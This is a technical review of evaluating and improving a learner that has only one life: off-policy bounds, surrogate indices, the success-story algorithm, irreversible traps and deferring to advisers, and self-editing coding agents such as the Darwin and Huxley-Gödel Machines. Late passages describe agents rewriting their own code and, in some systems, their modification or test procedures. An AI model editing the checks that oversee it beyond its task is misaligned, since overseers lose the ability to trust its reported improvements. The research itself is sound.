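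The recorded agents often visit both lanes and take every action with probability at least 1/6. But a gate erases the effect of the unknown first step, so only logs without gates help. At a horizon of 24, about one log in 22,400 has no gates. To be right 90% of the time, the best possible estimator needs 43 logs at a horizon of 4 and 143,982 at a horizon of 24. Seven runs of the new behaviour would be enough at either horizon, as would four of the old logs if they showed the lane after the first step.

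Jajoo built this example as a worst case, not as a typical navigation task, but something similar could happen with real robots. If a workshop replaces every gearbox after a few weeks, the logs may contain thousands of hours of driving but almost no data on a robot that never gets a new gearbox.

Other assumptions can make the problem easier. Zhu and Lu (2026) show in *A Covering Framework for Offline POMDPs Learning using Belief Space Metric* that the exponential growth can disappear if the world is smooth in a certain sense, so that histories leading to similar beliefs (the probabilities of the hidden states given the history) can stand in for one another. A gearbox that works normally until hour 2,000 and then breaks fits this assumption poorly.

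### Lower bounds from logs

Designers may want more than a best guess of a new behaviour's value before a robot adopts it. *High-Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) describes how to calculate a lower confidence bound, which the behaviour's true value exceeds with a chosen probability, such as 95%.

Hoeffding's inequality from the previous section gives a simple lower bound on the success rate. Suppose each life succeeds or fails, the new behaviour succeeds 80% of the time, and there are 10,000 logs. With 90% agreement at each of 10 steps, no weight exceeds 2.87 and the margin of error is 0.035, so the lower bound will be around 0.76. Over 100 steps, weights can reach 37,600 and the margin grows to about 460. The lower bound is then far below zero, which is useless because a success rate can't be negative.

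Thomas and colleagues get better bounds by capping the weighted totals at a threshold. If rewards are never negative, capping cannot raise the average, so a lower bound on the capped average is also a lower bound on the original average. Capping works well when the extreme values contribute little to the average. In the example with 100 steps, they contribute all of it, and a threshold of 1,000 would reduce the average from 0.8 to 0.02.

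The horizons in such experiments are short. In his dissertation, *Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Thomas (2015) compressed every 20 steps of the mountain car problem into one, which leaves about 20 decisions in a typical run of 400 steps.

Jiang and Li find strict bounds too pessimistic in practice and use approximate ones. In one experiment with up to 5,000 runs, a program switched to a new behaviour only if its approximate lower bound was better than the old behaviour's value. The program accepted good behaviours more readily with their estimator than with importance sampling. When they deliberately supplied bad behaviours, looser bounds led to worse choices with both estimators.

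*Bootstrapping with Models* (2016) also gives up the exact guarantee. It combines learned models with bootstrapping, which repeatedly draws new data sets at random from the logs, to measure how much the estimate varies. If every model leaves out wear, the estimates may agree closely and all be wrong. *Accountable Off-Policy Evaluation With Kernel Bellman Statistics* (2020) obtains tighter bounds than Thomas and colleagues, but it assumes that the horizon is infinite and that the true value function belongs to a class chosen in advance.

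A robot with no copies has only one long log, its own. *Minimax-Optimal Off-Policy Evaluation with Linear Function Approximation* (2020) gives a confidence bound that holds for a single log, even if the robot's behaviour changed during it. The bound relies on linear formulas to represent values, and the log can't include anything that would have killed the robot.

The world may also have changed since the robots made the logs. *Predictive Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Nonstationary Decision Problems* (Thomas, Theocharous and colleagues, 2017) found that, in digital marketing, such change appeared to be the main source of error in standard methods. The paper treats evaluation as a forecast. If the new behaviour's estimated earnings from the logs are 10 per hour for January, 9.5 for February and 9 for March, a forecast for April might be 8.5, while the plain average is 9.5. Such a forecast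 could account for a joint that gets steadily stiffer, but not for a gearbox that breaks without any earlier decline.

### Predicting late outcomes from early ones

Sometimes a manufacturer can try the new behaviour on a few robots for a short time and has complete lifetime records for older robots. It could use the old records to learn how early results relate to lifetime totals, then use that relationship to predict lifetime totals from the short trial. The economist Susan Athey and colleagues developed this approach for experiments on people and called the prediction a surrogate index.

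*The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) sets out their method and its assumptions. Let S be the early outcomes, X the characteristics known before the trial, and Y the long-term outcome. The index is

μ(S, X) = E[Y | S, X]

The evaluator estimates μ from the old records and calculates it for each robot in the trial. The difference between the average index under the new behaviour and under the old one is the estimated long-term effect. Three assumptions have to hold:

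- Nothing hidden influences both which behaviour a trial robot gets and how well it does. Assigning behaviours at random ensures this.
- Once S and X are known, the behaviour provides no further information about Y. This is called surrogacy, and it means that the early outcomes carry all of the behaviour's influence on the late one.
- The relationship between early and late outcomes is the same for the old robots as for those in the trial.

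*Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) checked a surrogate index against revenue over 18 months. Effects estimated from as little as the first month of data were indistinguishable from those based on the actual 18-month revenue. The index was also useful for choosing whom to target, whereas a policy that maximised revenue over the first one to six months did not detectably beat the status quo. This is encouraging, but it shows only that early data were sufficient for that treatment and those customers. The check also required the full 18 months of revenue data, and the equivalent check for a robot would require data from its whole lifetime.

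Companies often use something simpler. The simplest method described in *Evaluating for the long term* (2026), a report on industry practice, is the "autosurrogate". A company measures how much a metric changes in the short run, which the report defines as after seven days or the length of a typical experiment. It then uses that change, which it may multiply by a conversion factor, to predict how much the same metric will change in the long run.

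In the gearbox example, this method gives an estimate five times too high. Suppose all the old robots followed behaviour B or slower versions of it. Those that earned 450 in their first 500 hours earned 9,000 over their lives, and those that earned 400 earned 8,000, so the conversion factor is 20. Behaviour A earns 500 in a 500-hour trial, which predicts a lifetime total of 10,000, but its actual total is 2,000. Surrogacy fails because A affects the lifetime total through wear, which the early reward doesn't reflect.

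*Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) points out that surrogacy can fail even if a treatment affects the late outcome only through the early ones. If some old robots worked on smooth floors, they may have both earned more early on and lasted longer. Part of the link between early earnings and long life would then be due to the floor, and the index would overestimate the value of any behaviour that raises early earnings on an ordinary floor. In bad cases, a treatment improves the early outcome but harms the late one, which statisticians call the surrogate paradox.

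Athey and colleagues combine many early measurements to make surrogacy more plausible. The manufacturer could add gearbox wear to its measurements, which would show that A uses up a quarter of the gearbox's life in 500 hours. But none of the old robots wore out their gearboxes nearly that fast, so their records can't show how such wear affects a lifetime total. The manufacturer would need records from robots whose gearboxes wore that fast, or a separate test of how long the gearbox lasts.

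## Measuring reward during the one life

A robot with no copies can still record its rewards, note when it changed its behaviour, and compare its average reward per hour before and after the change. Schmidhuber developed this idea into the success-story algorithm in the 1990s, some years before he proposed the Gödel machine. *A general method for incremental self-improvement and multiagent learning* (Schmidhuber, 1999) describes a world without resets, in which the learner has only one training example of how useful any past change has been. That example is the average reward per unit of time since the change.

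### The success-story algorithm

*Shifting Inductive Bias with Success-Story Algorithm, Adaptive Levin Search, and Incremental Self-Improvement* (Schmidhuber, Zhao and Wiering, 1997) explains the method in detail. The learner's life runs from time 0 to time T, and the clock never resets. Learning counts as an action like any other, so 200 steps spent calculating a better route lower a robot's average reward.

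Before the robot changes part of its program, it saves a copy of the old part. From time to time it checks whether the changes have paid off. Let R(t) be the total reward up to time t, and let t₁ to t_n be the times of the changes that are still in force, from the earliest to the latest. After each check, the following must hold:

R(t)/t < [R(t) − R(t₁)]/(t − t₁) < … < [R(t) − R(t_n)]/(t − t_n)

The reward per step since each surviving change must be higher than the reward per step since the surviving change before it. For the first change, it must be higher than the reward per step over the robot's whole life so far. If the latest change fails this test, the robot restores the part of its program that the change replaced, then tests the change before that one. It continues until the condition holds or it is back to its original program. The robot keeps or undoes all changes made between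 two checks as a group.

Suppose a robot made one change at time 400, when its total reward was 30, and another at time 800, when its total was 76. It checks both changes at time 1,000, when its total is 100, and again at time 1,100, when its total is 108.

| Measured from | Reward per step at time 1,000 | Reward per step at time 1,100 |
|---|---|---|
| Birth | 100/1,000 = 0.100 | 108/1,100 = 0.098 |
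| First change | 70/600 = 0.117 | 78/700 = 0.111 |
| Second change | 24/200 = 0.120 | 32/300 = 0.107 |

At time 1,000 the rates increase from top to bottom, so both changes stay. At time 1,100 the rate since the second change is lower than the rate since the first, so the robot undoes the second change. It keeps the first because 0.111 is still higher than 0.098.

The condition holds exactly when the robot earns more reward per step in each stretch between surviving changes than in the stretch before. In the example, it earned 0.075 per step up to time 400 and 0.115 from then to time 800. For the second change to survive, the robot had to average more than 0.115 per step after time 800, and by time 1,100 it no longer did.

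Once the second change is removed, the whole period from 400 to 1,100 counts as one stretch with a rate of 0.111, down from the 0.115 the robot was earning before that change. A failed change therefore makes the next test easier to pass, and a third change that earned only 0.113 per step would survive.

### How long to wait before judging a change

A robot with a limited life has to decide how much of it to spend on evaluating each change. The success-story algorithm doesn't set aside any time for this, since the robot collects rewards as usual while it measures them. The algorithm also never finishes evaluating a change, because each check counts all the reward since the change, and a change that has passed a hundred checks can still fail the next one.

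The result can depend on when the robot checks. Suppose the agent can open one of Schmidhuber's two boxes in each trial. In trial n, the left box holds 100n francs and the right box holds 2ⁿ. The agent opens the left box in the first six trials, earning an average of 350 francs per trial, and then switches to the right box. A check after trial 7, 8 or 9 would undo the switch, because the right box would have averaged less than 350 francs per trial. A check after trial 10 would keep it, because the average since the switch would be 480. The later check gives the better result, since the right box holds more from trial 10 onwards, but the agent could not have known to wait.

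Schmidhuber and colleagues say there is no good way to fix the timing of checks in advance when nobody knows how long rewards will be delayed. They let the learner control the timing by making the instruction that postpones the next check part of the program the learner can change. Schmidhuber (2011), in *Lifelong Credit Assignment with the Success-Story Algorithm*, claims that the learner then learns to extend its evaluations until the reward statistics are reliable.

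However, waiting longer improves only the estimate of the reward rate after the change, because the robot can't collect any more data from before it. Suppose a robot earns a reward of 1 with probability 0.1 in each step. In 400 steps it should earn about 40, but about 18% of the time it earns 34 or less, a rate of at most 0.085. If that happens and the robot then makes a change that lowers the true rate to 0.09, it will probably keep the change even if it measures for another 100,000 steps, because 0.09 is still higher than the rate it measured before.

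### The 1997 experiments

Schmidhuber and colleagues tested the algorithm in simulation. In one experiment, an agent had to find goals in a maze of 23 by 23 fields. It could sense only whether the way ahead, to the left or to the right was free. The agent used universal search to look for programs that reached the goals. Whenever a program reached a goal, the agent raised the probabilities of the instructions in that program, so that later searches would try similar programs earlier. The agent had to find four goals in each of the first ten of 40 rounds, and the experimenters added a harder goal after every ten rounds.

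The agent needed 873,000 steps for all 40 rounds with the success-story algorithm, and 1.82 million when it kept every change. Universal search without learning took 39.4 million steps to find each of the four sets of goals once.

The algorithm helped most when the agent had adapted too closely to an earlier task. After finding the fifth goal, the agent strongly favoured the shortest program that reached it, which made the program for the sixth goal harder to find. Time passed without enough new reward, so the algorithm undid some of the changes. In its first round with six goals, the agent needed 85,000 steps, compared with 192,000 when it kept every change. By the end of the experiment, only 63 changes remained, compared with 996 without the algorithm.

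The maze was easier than a robot's life would be, because the experimenters put the agent back at its starting position before each new program, so only its clock and memory carried on without a reset. They also simulated each method at 95 learning rates and compared the methods at their best rates. A robot with one life could not choose its learning rate this way. The algorithm makes the choice less important, because with it the agent found all the goals at all 95 rates, whereas only small rates worked when the agent kept every change from one set of goals to the next.

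In another experiment, the learner wrote small arithmetic programs and could also change the probabilities with which it wrote them, including the probabilities of making further changes. It had to calculate five functions, from x + y up to (x + y − z)⁸. After about 100 million trials, or 940 million instructions, it could calculate the hardest one almost perfectly. It had changed itself about 500,000 times, and about 200 of those changes were still in effect.

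Schmidhuber and colleagues estimate that random search would have taken about 10¹⁷ trials, but they report no comparison with another learning method on this task. The task also suited the algorithm, because the experimenters moved on to harder functions only when the learner's reward was rising fast enough.

In another experiment, two agents had to find keys and open doors for each other before either could reach a goal. At first, one of them reached the goal about once every 300,000 cycles. Over a life of a billion cycles, the average time to reach it fell by a factor of 60. Several versions of Q-learning, a standard method that learns a value for each action, could not solve this task. But a billion cycles is a very long life for a physical robot. One that made a decision every second would make only 36 million in 10,000 hours.

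### What the reward since a change doesn't show

The algorithm credits a change with everything that happens after it, including things that would have happened anyway. Suppose a robot starts its 10,000-hour life in autumn and, whatever it does, earns a reward of 0.8 per hour in the cold half of the year and 1.2 in the warm half. In spring it changes the colour of its status light. Its reward per hour rises because of the season, but the algorithm credits the new colour and keeps it.

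The next autumn, the robot makes a useful change that adds 0.1 per hour. It now earns 0.9, less than the 1.2 it earned over the summer, so the algorithm undoes the change. Waiting a full year would not help, because the useful change would average 1.1 per hour over the year, still less than 1.2, and the new colour of the light would average 1.0, still more than 0.8.

Schmidhuber and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem, writing that the algorithm makes little sense in worlds where reward constantly falls no matter what the learner does. But it can work in some worlds that get harder. In a test with three agents that chased one another, each agent found changes that reduced its losses even though its opponents kept improving.

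The algorithm can restore an old program but not the state of the world in which that program worked. Suppose the robot from the first section uses behaviour B, which earns 0.9 per hour, for 1,000 hours and then switches to A, which earns 1 per hour until it ruins the gearbox after 2,000 hours. The switch passes every check in those 2,000 hours. Then the gearbox fails and the robot stops earning. About 222 hours later, the average since the switch drops below 0.9 and the algorithm restores B, but the robot can no longer move. If the robot had also made a useful change while using A, the algorithm would have undone that change first, because it always starts with the latest change.

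A measured reward rate covers only the past, unlike a lower bound calculated from a correct model, which covers hours that the robot has not yet lived. To apply past measurements to the future, Schmidhuber and colleagues assume that changes that have survived so far will remain useful until the next check. They acknowledge that this is an assumption, and say that no method is guaranteed to find the behaviour with the highest total reward in general environments.

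### Mistakes that nobody can undo

The gearbox raises a more general problem for robots that learn from experience. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) gives a simple example. A robot has two actions, a and b, and doesn't know which of two worlds it is in. In the first world, a earns a reward of 1 every time, while b puts the robot in a state where it earns nothing for the rest of its life. In the second, the effects of a and b are swapped.

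The robot has to choose its first action without any evidence. If it chooses action *a* with probability *p*, it loses almost everything with probability 1 − *p* in the first world and with probability *p* in the second. At least one of these probabilities is ½ or more. Over 10,000 steps, any learner therefore has an expected loss of about 5,000 or more in at least one of the two worlds, so no learner can guarantee nearly the best possible reward in both. If the robot knew that the first world had a probability of 99%, it could choose *a* and expect to lose only 1%, but it would have to know this before its first action.

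Kosoy calls a state like this a trap and says researchers commonly avoid the problem in two ways. Some assume that the world has no traps. Others divide time into episodes and either reset the world after each one or judge the learner only by what was still possible when the episode began. Judged this way, a robot that has fallen into a trap can still count as successful. Kosoy adds that algorithms designed to do well by this standard in sufficiently general worlds eventually enter every trap they encounter, because they explore at random. A robot that chooses between a and b at random in 1% of its steps will enter the trap after 200 steps on average.

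*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) proves a related result about endless lives. An agent is asymptotically optimal if, in every world a computer program could generate, its prospects eventually get arbitrarily close to the best still achievable from its current position. A weaker version requires this only on average over time. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019) presents an agent called Inq that meets the stronger standard. The more Inq expects to learn from an expedition, the more likely it is to go on it.

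Cohen and colleagues show that such an agent will, with probability 1, end up either destroyed or incapacitated. The argument runs roughly as follows.

1. Suppose the agent at some point stops trying a certain sequence of actions. There is a possible world that fits everything it has seen so far and in which that sequence leads to nearly the highest reward for ever. In that world the agent would never find the reward, so it would not be asymptotically optimal. It therefore has to keep trying everything.
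2. If some sequence of actions has at least a small fixed chance of destroying the agent, and the agent keeps getting the opportunity to try it, it will eventually be destroyed.
3. The agent can escape only if such opportunities stop coming. Cohen and colleagues call this incapacitation, since an advanced agent in the real world that can no longer do anything to destroy itself must have lost a great many other abilities too. A robot stuck at the bottom of a pit might be an example.

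The proof assumes that the real world doesn't offer close to the maximum reward forever, because an agent that had found such a reward could stop exploring. The theorem shows that the guarantee is a poor goal for a robot that can break, but not that the robot will destroy itself within any particular time, such as 10,000 hours.

The success-story algorithm doesn't offer this guarantee, but it also needs exploration. In the experiment with arithmetic functions, Schmidhuber and colleagues kept the probability of every instruction at or above 0.001. If a robot had a 0.001 chance of carrying out a fatal instruction at each step, its chance of surviving 10,000 steps would be about 1 in 22,000.

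### Asking someone who knows the traps

Kosoy's remedy lets the robot hand some decisions to an adviser, who might be a human. The robot starts with a finite list of hypotheses about how the world works and how the adviser behaves. At regular intervals it picks a hypothesis at random, weighted by current probability, and follows the best plan under that hypothesis. Before each action, the robot checks whether any hypothesis that is still plausible implies that the adviser would never take that action in that situation. If one does, the robot lets the adviser act instead and learns from what the adviser does.

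The adviser must never enter a trap and must have at least a small chance of taking the best action, but it doesn't otherwise need to be good at the job. In the example with two worlds, the robot can let the adviser take the first step. If the adviser chooses a, the robot learns that a is safe and can act without the adviser from then on.

Kosoy proves that the robot's total loss grows with the ¾ power of the horizon, and the number of decisions it hands over to an adviser with the ¼ power. Ignoring constant factors, a robot with a horizon of 10,000 steps would lose about 1,000 and ask for help about ten times. But with ten hypotheses, five actions and an adviser who takes the best action 10% of the time, the bound on the loss at that horizon is more than seven times the most the robot could lose, even if mistakes outside the traps cause no loss and the one constant that Kosoy leaves unspecified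 is 1. On the same assumptions, the bound falls below the maximum possible loss only at a horizon of about 35 million steps. The algorithm may do much better than its bound, but there is no proof that it does over a short life.

Cohen and colleagues propose a similar agent, called Mentee, which leaves its exploration to a mentor. It is more likely to defer to the mentor when it expects to learn more from doing so. In the long run it does at least as well as the mentor, and the probability that it defers falls to zero. In a simple simulated world with traps and a weak mentor, it did better than the mentor and the existing asymptotically optimal agents.

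Both proposals rely on the adviser to know where the traps are. People know a lot about cliffs and thin ice, but an adviser who has never seen a gearbox after 2,000 hours of behaviour A may well recommend that behaviour.

### Tuning a learner on part of its life

Designers must also choose some settings before a learner's life begins, such as how strongly it reacts to each new experience and how often it explores. Researchers usually choose them by testing many options, each for a whole simulated lifetime, and reporting the results of the best. In *K-percent Evaluation for Lifelong Reinforcement Learning*, Mesbahi, Mohammad Panahi and colleagues (2024) asked what happens if designers can test each option for only k percent of the lifetime.

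In one experiment by Mesbahi and colleagues, an agent moved a paddle to catch falling objects. Every 10,000 steps, they swapped two entries in what the agent saw. A life lasted 10 million steps and k was 1, so each short test lasted 1% of a life, or 100,000 steps, and included about ten of the thousand swaps. The agent used DQN, a method in which a neural network estimates the value of each action. With the settings that had done best in the short tests, its performance collapsed after the first 100,000 steps. The researchers tried three ways of choosing the best settings, and none prevented the collapse.

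The same thing happened when the agent had to balance a pole on a cart, even though nothing in that environment ever changed. Later surprises that the short tests missed therefore can't be the only cause of the failure.

Longer tests did not always solve the problem. In a larger world, the value of some items switched between −1 and +2 every 150,000 steps. Mesbahi and colleagues tested settings for 20% of a life of 1.5 million steps, long enough for the agent to experience both values once. The chosen settings did better than the standard ones at first but worse over the whole life. In a fourth experiment, which used a different learning method, SAC, a simulated four-legged robot had to walk for the first half of a million-step life and then run. Settings chosen on 1% of that life, when the robot only had to walk, helped it learn to walk sooner, but it then learned almost nothing about running.

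In the paddle task, short tests favoured a learning rate of 0.001, while tests over the full life favoured 0.0001. In the pole task, the agent explored in 1% of its steps with the settings chosen by short tests and in 10% with those chosen by full ones. Short tests probably favoured fast learning and little exploration because these bring in more reward early on, and a short test measures only early reward. The 500-hour trial in the first section favoured behaviour A for much the same reason. Performance in both tasks improved as k increased.

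Some methods designed to keep a neural network able to learn did much better after short tests, but no method was best everywhere. Holding the network's weights close to their initial values worked best in the world with changing items but made the four-legged robot perform worse. Layer normalization, which rescales the signals inside the network, consistently did well with the pole but failed in the world with changing items. A designer choosing a method would have to know which kind of world the robot would live in, or use more of its life to find out.

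Mesbahi, Mohammad Panahi and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position: Lifetime tuning is incompatible with continual reinforcement learning* that researchers can't tell which continual learning methods suit a long life if designers can tune every method over a full lifetime, because all the methods then succeed equally. The newer methods do better than the others only when designers have to tune on a fraction of the lifetime.

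Even this stricter test allows more tuning than a robot with one life could do, because it limits the length of each trial but not the number of trials. For the paddle task, Mesbahi and colleagues list ranges of settings that allow 960 combinations, and they ran each combination they tested ten times. If they tested every combination, the tuning took 960 million steps, or 96 lifetimes. A robot that spent 1% of a 10,000-hour life on tuning could test one combination for 100 hours, with no other combination to compare it with.

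## Short tests in place of proof in self-editing programs

A program that fixes bugs in other software can try hundreds of versions of itself without wearing anything out, because the computer restores each task's original files after a failed attempt. Since 2025, several groups have used this to build systems that keep the Gödel machine's aim of useful self-rewriting but replace its proof with a test on coding tasks.

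Short trials that can be repeated from the same starting point avoid all four obstacles from the first section. But the score is the share of test tasks a version solves, not its total reward over a life.

Wang, Piękos, Schmidhuber and colleagues (2026) list the assumptions of this simpler setting in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*. Only the final program's score counts, not what the system gains or loses along the way. The expected result of a test doesn't depend on when it happens or what came before. Each rewrite uses exactly one unit of the budget, and proofs use none. The first two assumptions fail for the gasoline robot, because it has to refuel while it learns, and a depot that it empties in one trial is still empty in the next.

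### The Darwin Gödel Machine

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) argues that most changes to an AI system cannot in practice be proved beneficial. For example, a tool for running tests might help one language model and confuse another. The paper's system starts with a single coding agent, made up of a language model and Python code that gives the model instructions and two tools, one for running commands and one for editing files. The agent improves itself by editing this code, and the model never changes.

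The system keeps an archive of versions. In each iteration it picks a parent from the archive, favouring versions with high scores and few children. A version with a middling score and no children can therefore be more likely to be picked than the top scorer with ten children, and every version has some chance. The parent reads the logs of its own test results, proposes a new feature and writes it into a copy of its code. If the child can still edit code, it joins the archive. Otherwise the system discards it and loses only one iteration, so a disastrous rewrite is not a trap in Kosoy's sense.

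Testing is staged to save money. The main test is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real tasks from Python projects, each with automatic tests for a proposed fix. Every child first attempts 10 tasks, and those that show they can edit code attempt 50 more. A child that solves over 40% of these 60 and ranks among the two best in the archive attempts another 140.

After 80 iterations, the best version solved 50.0% of the tasks, up from 20.0% for the first. On Polyglot, a set of tasks in several programming languages, a second run raised the score from 14.2% to 30.7%. The useful changes included an editing tool that replaces single strings instead of whole files, and a routine that makes several attempts and uses another model to choose the best.

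The highest of many noisy scores is biased upward, but luck explains little of this rise. If all 80 versions still had a 20% chance of solving each task, the luckiest would solve about 33% of the first 60 tasks, and after another 140 its score over all 200 would drop to about 24%.

Zhang and colleagues also tested the best version from each run on the other benchmark, which that run had not used. The version from the SWE-bench run solved 28.9% of Polyglot tasks, about twice as many as the starting version. The version from the Polyglot run solved 24.5% of SWE-bench tasks, a small gain over the starting version's 20.0%.

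The archive seems to have helped. The best SWE-bench version descended from two versions that scored below their own parents, at iterations 4 and 56. A variant that always edited its latest working version did worse, and so did one in which the original agent made all the edits. One run on SWE-bench took about two weeks.

The system can't edit the rules for choosing parents and maintaining the archive. *Hyperagents* and *Gödel Agent*, two other projects, make the modification procedure editable as well, according to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026).

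The score has turned out to be a poor measure. The research organisation Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its page *SWE-bench Verified*. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reports an audit of the 27.6% of tasks that models often failed. At least 59.4% of these, or about 16% of the whole set, have tests that reject correct solutions. The tests can also be too lenient. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers of the original projects reviewed fixes that had passed the automatic tests and would have rejected many of them.

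### A version's score and its descendants

Zhang and colleagues assume that a version with a higher coding score is also better at improving itself, since improving itself is a coding task. This is another surrogate assumption, like using early earnings to predict a robot's lifetime total. Wang, Piękos and colleagues tested Zhang's assumption by comparing each version's score with the best score among its descendants.

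They propose a different predictor, based on a version's clade, which is the version and all its descendants. They take the term from the biologist Julian Huxley. The estimate for a version is the number of successful tests in its clade divided by the total number of tests there. Suppose each version is tested on 60 tasks. Version A solves 30 and its two children solve 24 and 21, while version B solves 24 and its two children solve 33 and 36. The Darwin Gödel Machine would favour A, because A scored 50% and B scored 40%. The clade estimate favours B, at 93/180, or 52%, compared with 75/180, or 42%, for A.

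The table shows how well each predictor correlated with the score of the best descendant, with more weight on versions that had more tests. To keep the comparison fair, the clade estimate left out the branch that contained the best descendant. The Self-Improving Coding Agent, an earlier system, also relies on a version's own score.

| System | Predictor | 60 SWE-bench tasks | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|---|
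| Darwin Gödel Machine | Own score | 0.285 | 0.383 |
| Self-Improving Coding Agent | Own score | 0.444 | 0.274 |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | Clade estimate | 0.778 | 0.626 |

A correlation of 0.285 means that a version's own score accounts for only about 8% of the variation in its best descendant's score. The clade estimate's advantage on the SWE-bench tasks depends partly on the weighting, since the three correlations are 0.406, 0.444 and 0.512 without it. On Polyglot, the gap is wider without weighting than with it.

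*CATArena* (2025) had coding agents revise their programs over repeated tournaments and found only a weak correlation between an agent's first score and its later improvement. Claude 4 led the first round of chess with a score of 0.90 and then got worse.

The Huxley-Gödel Machine uses the clade estimate to choose parents. For each version, it draws a random number from a distribution centred near the estimate, and the version with the highest number produces a child. The distribution is wider for versions with few tests, so they still have a chance of being chosen. This method is called Thompson sampling. After each task, the system also decides whether to test an existing version again or create a new one. Under its rule, 800 tests allow for about 55 versions, an average of about 15 tests each, with more tests for the promising ones.

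Three self-editing systems were each allowed 800 tests and started from the same program, which solved 40% of the 60 SWE-bench tasks. The Huxley-Gödel Machine found a version that solved 56.7% (34 tasks), compared with 53.3% (32) for the Darwin Gödel Machine and 50.0% (30) for the Self-Improving Coding Agent, which ran into repeated errors after 360 tests. Gaps of two tasks are hardly enough to rank the systems. The difference in computing time is more convincing, since the Huxley-Gödel Machine used 517 processor-hours and the Darwin Gödel Machine used 1,231.

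A longer search used all 500 tasks and 8,000 tests. The version it found was tried on 207 tasks from a related set that the search had not used. It solved 83 of them, and the starting program solved 72.

Wang and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, a system that knew the true expected score of the best member of each clade (a version and all its descendants) could make the same decisions as a Gödel machine. Their system only estimates this score, by going back to old versions and branching from them again. A robot with one life has a single line of descent, so it can learn how good its present program's descendants are only by living through them.

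Repeated testing can also show that a supposed improvement did not make an agent better. *Beneath the Surface* (2026) tested sixteen "champions", the agents that various self-improvement methods had picked as their best. Each champion and the agent it had evolved from went through the champion's whole benchmark eight times. Eight champions were better than the agents they had evolved from in both reliability (how consistently an agent solves tasks) and coverage (how many it can solve at all). Three were worse in both, and the other five had mixed results.

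### A budget for false acceptances

Suppose a system tests 1,000 useless rewrites, and each test has a 5% chance of wrongly accepting the rewrite. The system will accept about 50 of them. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false acceptance passes one half after 14 tests.

Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, deal with this by giving the system a budget for errors that has to last for all its tests. If the budget is 5%, test number k may wrongly accept a useless rewrite with a probability of at most

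α_k = 0.05 × 6/(π²k²)

The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … equals π²/6, so the α_k never add up to more than 0.05, however many tests there are. The probability that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their probabilities. The chance that the system ever accepts a useless rewrite is therefore at most 5%, even if it tests rewrites for ever. The tests don't have to be independent, and the system may use earlier results to choose its next rewrite. But it has to choose the rewrite, the test and α_k before it collects the new data, and a failed test still uses up its α_k.

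One suitable test uses bets like those in Chen and Weng's method. The old and new versions attempt the same randomly chosen tasks. The system's wealth rises when only the new version solves a task and falls when only the old one does. The system accepts the rewrite if its wealth reaches 1/α_k, which happens with probability at most α_k if the rewrite is useless.

| Test number | Permitted chance of a false acceptance | Wealth needed for acceptance |
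|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0% | 33 |
| 2 | 0.76% | 132 |
| 10 | 0.03% | 3,290 |
| 1,000 | 0.000003% | 33 million |

The evidence needed grows much more slowly than these thresholds, because wealth multiplies. Wu and colleagues give a formula for a simpler test with a fixed number of tasks. At a constant level of 5%, about 8,400 paired attempts are enough for a 90% chance of accepting a rewrite that raises the success rate by 5 percentage points. At the level for test 1,000, it takes about 25,800, roughly three times as many.

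Computers can often run this many tests, but a robot usually can't. If one attempt takes an hour, 8,400 pairs of attempts take 16,800 hours, and the robot will last only 10,000.

Any schedule with a finite total would work, and Wu and colleagues mostly use 0.05/[k(k + 1)] in their experiments. In the first experiment, a program calculated areas under 36 curves and could change how finely it divided each curve. Its score was the share of areas it got right to within 0.001. The researchers simulated 2,000 runs of 40 proposals each. When the program adopted any change that looked better on eight paired tasks, 76.5% of runs included at least one change that didn't help. With the error budget, none did, and the average final score rose from 75.8% to 77.7%, but this took almost nine times as much testing. Ordinary tests at 5% each also made no errors and led to the same score with less testing.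 With a stricter tolerance of 0.0001, even the quick eight-task check made no errors, so the extra testing had no benefit.

A second experiment used artificial rewrites known to be helpful, useless or harmful. The budget reduced the share of runs with a false acceptance from 3.4–4.0% to 0.15–0.2%. Nearly all the false acceptances it prevented were of useless rewrites, which do little damage. Ordinary tests accepted a harmful rewrite in at most one run in 2,000.

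The budget also made the system miss real improvements. When the larger gains were 0.25, the system accepted an average of 5.0 useful rewrites per run under the budget, compared with 5.4 using ordinary tests. When they were 0.10, it accepted 0.32 instead of 1.30, and the total gain fell by about three quarters. With at most 512 observations per test, a rewrite with a gain of 0.10 had a 28.7% chance of passing an ordinary test and a 4.6% chance of passing the tenth test under the budget. Wu and colleagues calculate that no test with the same limits could have raised that 4.6% chance above 14.6%.

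They also tried the method on a neural network that sorts photographs into 100 categories. In each of two rounds, the system trained three copies of the current network with different learning rates and proposed the copy that did best on development data. The first candidate was 11.7 percentage points more accurate than the current network on that data. On 25,000 new random draws from a separate pool of images, only the candidate was right 3,941 times and only the current network was right 954 times, so the system adopted the candidate. The second candidate gained 0.4 points on the development data, but on new draws only the candidate was right 401 times and only the current network was right 405 times, so the system kept the current network. In a final check on other images, the accuracy of these two networks differed by less than 0.04 points. This shows that the procedure works in practice,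 but two decisions are too few to show how often it makes mistakes.

An earlier run with 40 proposals had adopted two changes. The current version of the paper treats that run as exploratory. When Wu and colleagues recalculated the evidence for the second change under plausible assumptions, the lower bound on the improvement was below zero.

A system with a fixed error budget may eventually stop improving. Wu and colleagues prove that if each test uses at most 512 observations, as in the artificial experiment, the system will accept only finitely many rewrites, even if it never runs out of good ones. This is because the thresholds rise without limit, but 512 observations can provide only a limited amount of evidence. Their proof gives no useful estimate of when the system would stop accepting rewrites.

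The guarantee is also much narrower than a Gödel machine's. A rewrite is guaranteed only to score higher than the current version on a fixed type of task, not to be a better choice than continuing to search. The program is also not allowed to edit the part of the system that runs the tests and tracks the budget, whereas a Gödel machine can rewrite even its proof searcher.

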